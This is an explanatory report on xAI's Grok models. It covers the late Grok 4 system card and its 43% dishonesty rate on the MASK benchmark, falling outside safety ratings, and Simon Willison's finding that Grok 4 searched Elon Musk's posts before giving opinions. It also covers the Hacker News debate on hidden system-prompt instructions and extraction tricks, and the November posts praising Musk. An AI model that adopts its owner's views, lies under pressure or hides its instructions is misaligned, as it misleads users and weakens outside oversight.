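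A commenter in the earlier "Jewish executives" thread wondered whether the update would reach companies that use Grok through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and what Microsoft would do about it. According to xAI, the old instructions affected only the @grok bot, so those customers shouldn't have received them. They would still get the underlying model, and Microsoft later offered Grok 4. On its *Grok 4* page, Microsoft warns that its own evaluations found the model "less aligned" than others it tested and sold in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests.

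### The missing system card

xAI also released Grok 4 without a system card, a developer's report on a model's safety tests and known risks. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a break with other major labs' practice, according to Nolan (2025) in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He said he had hesitated to post because he works for a competitor, according to Al-Sibai in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*.

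Both men worked for competitors, and OpenAI and Google had also released models before publishing the cards. But those companies had usually published something eventually. xAI had also signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments.

xAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether a card existed. The nearest thing to a reply came from Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who advises the company. He denied that it had done no safety testing and said that it had run "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no results. Marks had asked which tests xAI ran and whether it ran them properly, and Hendrycks's answer didn't help with either question.

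The criticism doesn't seem to have had its own Hacker News thread, but a commenter in the launch discussion had noticed the missing card and suspected that xAI would never publish one. xAI did publish one, the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

The card is seven pages long before its references, and some of its results are good. xAI tested Grok 4 on thousands of requests for help with serious crimes, in several languages, and reported that the model answered almost none, even when testers added jailbreaks. But on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to lie, Grok 4 contradicted its own beliefs 43% of the time.

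xAI's "primary safeguard" against dishonesty, political bias and manipulation was to add instructions against them to the system prompt, the same layer that had failed in May and again in July. The card doesn't mention the July posts or report a test for hate speech, and its results cover the Grok website and the version for developers, not the @grok bot. It does include a test of sycophancy, but that measures whether a user's wrong hint leads the model to answer a factual question incorrectly, not whether it echoes an extremist thread.

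xAI published a risk management framework along with the card. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the framework's threshold for misalignment was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that the author thinks has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. Grok 4 met the threshold with a rate of 43%. xAI had not replied to the post some days after it appeared.

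Later cards describe more work on the model itself. According to the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI trained the model on examples of reasoning about its refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning to improve its judgment of what to refuse. This is closer to what Bicking thought was missing, because a careless prompt edit can't delete training, though it may still override it. The primary purpose of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026), as stated in the card, is to detail the model's capabilities. It has sections on cyberattacks, biological weapons, self-harm, honesty and sycophancy, but its table of contents lists no test of political bias, although the Grok 4 card included one.

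Outside ratings of xAI's safety practices have fallen. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gave the company a D, scoring it 1.23 on a scale where an A is 4. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published a year later, gave it an F, with a score of 0.65. Between the winter and summer editions, xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh of nine. It failed on current harms, existential safety and governance, and its best marks were Ds, for its safety framework and for sharing information. The seven reviewers saw "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and found no procedure linking the company's risk thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

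The grade depends partly on disclosure, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that xAI didn't answer the institute's survey. Axios also noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Some of the grade's fall since winter may come from two new indicators, including one on how companies respond to major safety incidents. The grade uses evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so it doesn't reflect the Grok 4.6 card or the Grok Build uploads.

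## Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions and the question of his influence

On 11 July, two days after the launch, Willison (2025) described in *Grok* how he checked the reports that Grok 4 consulted Musk's opinions. He paid $22.50 for a month's subscription and asked Grok for a one-word answer to "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict".

Grok 4 displays a summary of its reasoning, so he could follow what it did:

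1. It noted that it had no personal opinions but was "built to seek truth", and that a search might help with a controversial topic.
2. It searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict.
3. It searched X for posts from Musk's account containing the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Musk's stance, it reasoned, "could provide context, given his influence".
4. It answered "Israel".

Willison then replaced "who do you" with "who should one" in his prompt. This time Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X, and wrote a long reply with a table of arguments on each side, although he had asked for a one-word answer.

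The original question didn't always give the same result either. Willison had seen two other people's examples of Grok searching for Musk's views, but in a third person's example it searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". This variation led to a long argument on Hacker News about whether language models are random or only look random to people who can't control the settings. The distinction hardly matters for this test, because Grok app users couldn't fix the settings, and one run of one question proves little.

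However, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), Grok's logs also showed it searching for Musk's opinions on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. It didn't search for his opinion on the best type of mango.

### Was there a hidden instruction?

Willison doubted that anyone had told Grok to do this and thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended". Grok would recite its system prompt to anyone who asked, and the prompt contained nothing about consulting Musk. Its instructions for controversial questions were to find sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" and to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Willison also got Grok to recite the instructions for its search tool, which didn't mention Musk either. His best guess was that Grok "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so when asked for its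 opinion, its reasoning often leads it to check what Musk thinks.

Many commenters in the Hacker News thread on his post found this far too generous. Several asserted that xAI must have hidden an instruction. One suggested that the prompt could first tell Grok not to disagree with Musk, and then to recite only the text below a certain line whenever a user asked for the prompt.

Willison replied that this would be risky, since users have many tricks for extracting a prompt, such as asking for it in French. Another commenter pointed out that xAI could use ordinary software to block any reply too similar to the hidden text, rather than rely on the model to keep it secret. That would stop word-for-word copies, but a translation or paraphrase might still get through.

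The prompt that Willison obtained can't rule out a hidden instruction, but it is evidence against one. It included the line about "politically incorrect" claims, which xAI had removed from Grok 3's prompt after the Hitler posts. A company preparing a sanitized version for curious users would probably have cut that line first. An instruction to consult Musk also doesn't explain why Grok looked up its own statements in one of the examples.

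One commenter thought the visible prompt was enough to explain the searches. If Grok has to represent all stakeholders, distrust the media and answer in one word, it might settle on its own chief stakeholder, Musk. But Willison also asked for one word in his second question, presumably under the same prompt, and Grok produced a table, seemingly because that question didn't include the word "you".

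Others suspected Grok's training, which can't be checked by having Grok recite its prompt. One commenter suggested that Musk ordered his researchers to make Grok agree with him, they rewarded it for checking his opinions, and nobody thought to change the interface that displays the searches. Willison replied that if he were Musk and wanted this, he would have made sure the searches were hidden. That is a reasonable argument against a careful plan but less persuasive against a careless one, and xAI had released two careless changes to Grok in the previous two months. A commenter also raised the possibility of malicious compliance, in which an employee follows a bad order in the most embarrassing way available.

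### Choosing a model that agrees with the boss

One reply accepted that Willison might be right but argued that xAI was still responsible. The commenter recalled the linguist Noam Chomsky telling a journalist that he didn't doubt the man's sincerity, but that "if you believed something different, you wouldn't be sitting where you're sitting". Chomsky's point was that a news organization doesn't need to give its journalists orders if it hires people who already hold the views it wants. Similarly, xAI doesn't need to tell Grok to follow Musk if it is more likely to release a model that already does. Another commenter went further, saying that a company intends a behavior if it rejects models until it finds one that has it.

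Someone objected that Chomsky's argument also applies to Chomsky, since broadcasters may invite him because his opinions are unusual. The objection does little to defend xAI, because a company choosing between versions of a model can select for agreement even if Chomsky was wrong about the BBC. A more serious problem is that nobody outside xAI knows which versions it rejected or why. Selection would also be more likely to produce a model whose answers already match Musk's than one that has to look them up. The argument does show that "nobody ordered it" and "it was an accident" are different claims, which much of the thread treated as the same.

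Some commenters didn't see a scandal. One noted that the question asked for Grok's personal view, and that a more general wording of it got a balanced reply. In the discussion of Grok 4's launch, somebody called channeling Musk an eccentric way to answer such a question, but "not entirely an invalid option." Another wrote that people who care about AI alignment should want a machine that defers to its maker. This commenter would have accepted an answer in which Grok openly said it was repeating Musk's opinion.

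The openness of that imagined answer matters because a user who read only the word "Israel" would have had to expand the reasoning to learn where it came from. A firm that builds a customer service tool on Grok might also want a model that defers to a company about what a product may do, but it would have little use for one that adopts the politics of the company's owner. As Willison (2025) told the Associated Press, "if I'm going to build software on top of it, I need transparency".

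### Trials on other chatbots

Commenters also asked Grok's competitors similar questions. One used a prompt that pressed the model to weigh the arguments about the war in Gaza and finish with a one-word answer. Claude Opus 4 answered "Palestine", and the commenter said GPT-4o reliably did too. OpenAI's o3 wouldn't answer. A second commenter also got "Palestine" from GPT-4o, while Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to take a side. One person said these models can be made to give an opinion with a little effort, but never search for what Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks.

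These trials show that Grok wasn't the only model to give a one-word opinion on Gaza. They are weaker evidence about the searches, because the prompt was much longer than Willison's, most people reported a single run, and nobody said whether the other models had a tool for searching X.

In a better-designed trial, a commenter tested Willison's theory directly by telling Claude and GPT that xAI had built them, giving both a tool for searching X and asking them the same question. Claude searched 22 accounts and GPT searched 15, including those of governments, human rights groups and newspapers. Neither searched Musk's account, although both said afterwards that xAI had built them and that Musk owned it.

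If knowing the owner's name were enough, at least one of the other models might have checked Musk's posts. But as a reply pointed out, their makers had already trained them, so a sentence in a prompt may not give them Grok's identity. Some evidence suggests that such a sentence can still change a model's behavior. In the launch discussion, a commenter described Anthropic research in which telling a model that someone else had created it greatly changed which harmful requests it would carry out. Most likely, Grok did infer whom to consult, and something in its training, deliberate or not, made this inference easier for it than for the others.

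### The fix of 15 July

xAI's account came close to Willison's guess. By 13 July it had added a note to the system prompt saying that taking preferences from its developers' public remarks was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", as The Decoder reported. The note added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". In its statement of 15 July, xAI added the reasoning behind the searches: an AI has no opinion of its own, so Grok looked for one "to align itself with the company".

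Willison (2025) quotes the new instruction, which required Grok to base its answers on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If asked about those preferences, Grok was to give its own reasoned view. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a later copy of the prompt, which also lets Grok ignore a user's demand for a particular format on a subjective political question, and this would cover Willison's request for a one-word answer.

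xAI had an obvious interest in calling the behavior an unprompted inference, and it published no tests. Still, the promise of a fix to the model was a useful admission. If the tendency was in the model itself, the new instruction could only tell Grok to resist it.

### November 2025: better than LeBron James

Four months later, the @grok bot began praising Musk at every opportunity. It rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, funnier than Jerry Seinfeld and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ, according to The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird*. Some of the posts soon disappeared. When the reporter asked the private chatbot to compare Musk with James, it said James had the better physique.

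xAI had updated its published prompts three days earlier. They told Grok not to base answers on beliefs stated by Musk, xAI or past Grok posts, and The Verge found nothing in them that clearly explained the praise. An instruction much like July's was therefore in the published text while the bot was calling its owner a better fighter than Superman. Strictly speaking, the bot wasn't disobeying it, because praising Musk is different from borrowing his opinions. But the July fix had dealt with one symptom, and Grok's partiality to Musk could show itself in other ways.

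Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into "saying absurdly positive things about me". Some users were certainly baiting it, for example by asking whether Musk would be the best in the world at drinking urine. But The Daily Beast's *Musk makes his Hitler-loving chatbot praise him as a handsome genius* objected that many of the prompts were open-ended. Baiting also doesn't explain why Grok kept choosing Musk over people who are plainly better at the activity in question.

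The press also offered an unproven explanation, that someone had reprogrammed Grok. The summary under the headline of 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* stated this as fact, but the article's first sentence said only that it had "seemingly" happened.

Hacker News commenters added little to The Verge's story. Its thread had 37 points, and many of the comments were about why the forum suppresses links to 404 Media. Those who discussed Grok mostly blamed Musk's vanity, without suggesting how it had influenced the model. In a second thread, with 28 points, a commenter asked Grok to name the world's greatest human. The answer listed seven candidates, starting with Einstein and ending with Musk, and included the caveat that Grok "might be a tad biased". Another commenter was glad that Grok was proving untrustworthy in such a "spectacular (and funny) way",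 because a version that competently nudged people towards its owner's politics would be worse.

xAI's own tests from that week give Musk's explanation some support. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, the company reported that the new model gave in to a user's wrong hint 19% of the time when it reasoned first and 23% when it didn't, against 7% for Grok 4. A model that gives in more easily should be easier to bait. But the test has nothing to do with Musk, and xAI described Grok 4.1 as a model for its web and mobile apps, without mentioning the bot. If the new model alone were to blame, the private chatbot should have praised him too.

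### Four routes from Musk to an answer

Musk's influence could reach Grok's answers through an order to his staff, an edit to the system prompt, the choice of training data, or the model's own inference about its owner. Commenters often treated these as one explanation, "Musk did it." They do overlap, because staff would have to carry out an order by changing the prompt or the training.

The best evidence for a direct order comes from an incident outside the three main scandals. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his long-standing concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). In the three scandals, the evidence is less direct. xAI denied that Musk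 had any part in the February prompt edit, and whoever made the May edit remains unidentified. Musk may not always need to give an order. One commenter imagined developers so tired of his complaints about Grok's wrong opinions that they made it match his just to stop the bug reports.

The evidence is strongest for influence through prompt edits. A changed prompt caused the May replies and, if xAI's account is right, the Hitler posts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the Times measured the political effect of such changes by asking Grok 41 political questions from the research organization NORC under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. By 11 July the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left,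 mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

Musk said he planned to retrain Grok on a rewritten body of knowledge, but no incident clearly shows the result. Several commenters guessed that xAI had given Musk's posts extra weight in training, which would explain the July searches, but they had no way to check. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares conversations about abortion held with Grok 3 in February 2026 and with Grok 4.3 that July, varying the user's political identity. Grok 3 rarely took a position at first, while Grok 4.3 did so much more often. Grok 4.3 also adjusted its answers to suit conservatives but, unlike Grok 3, did not do so for liberals. The change matches Musk's public statements, but the data don't show what caused it. Nobody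 can rerun the comparison, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

The July searches are the only incident that supports the idea that Grok itself inferred it should consult Musk's opinions. Willison's evidence, the varying results and xAI's statement together make a good case for this. Of all the explanations for Musk's influence, commenters were least willing to believe this one, perhaps because it leaves no one to blame.

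The November praise doesn't clearly belong to any of the four. The difference between the bot and the private chatbot suggests a cause specific to X, such as an unpublished instruction or the posts the bot was reading. An outsider would need the complete text the model received before it wrote one of the deleted replies to tell these apart, but xAI has published only the prompt.
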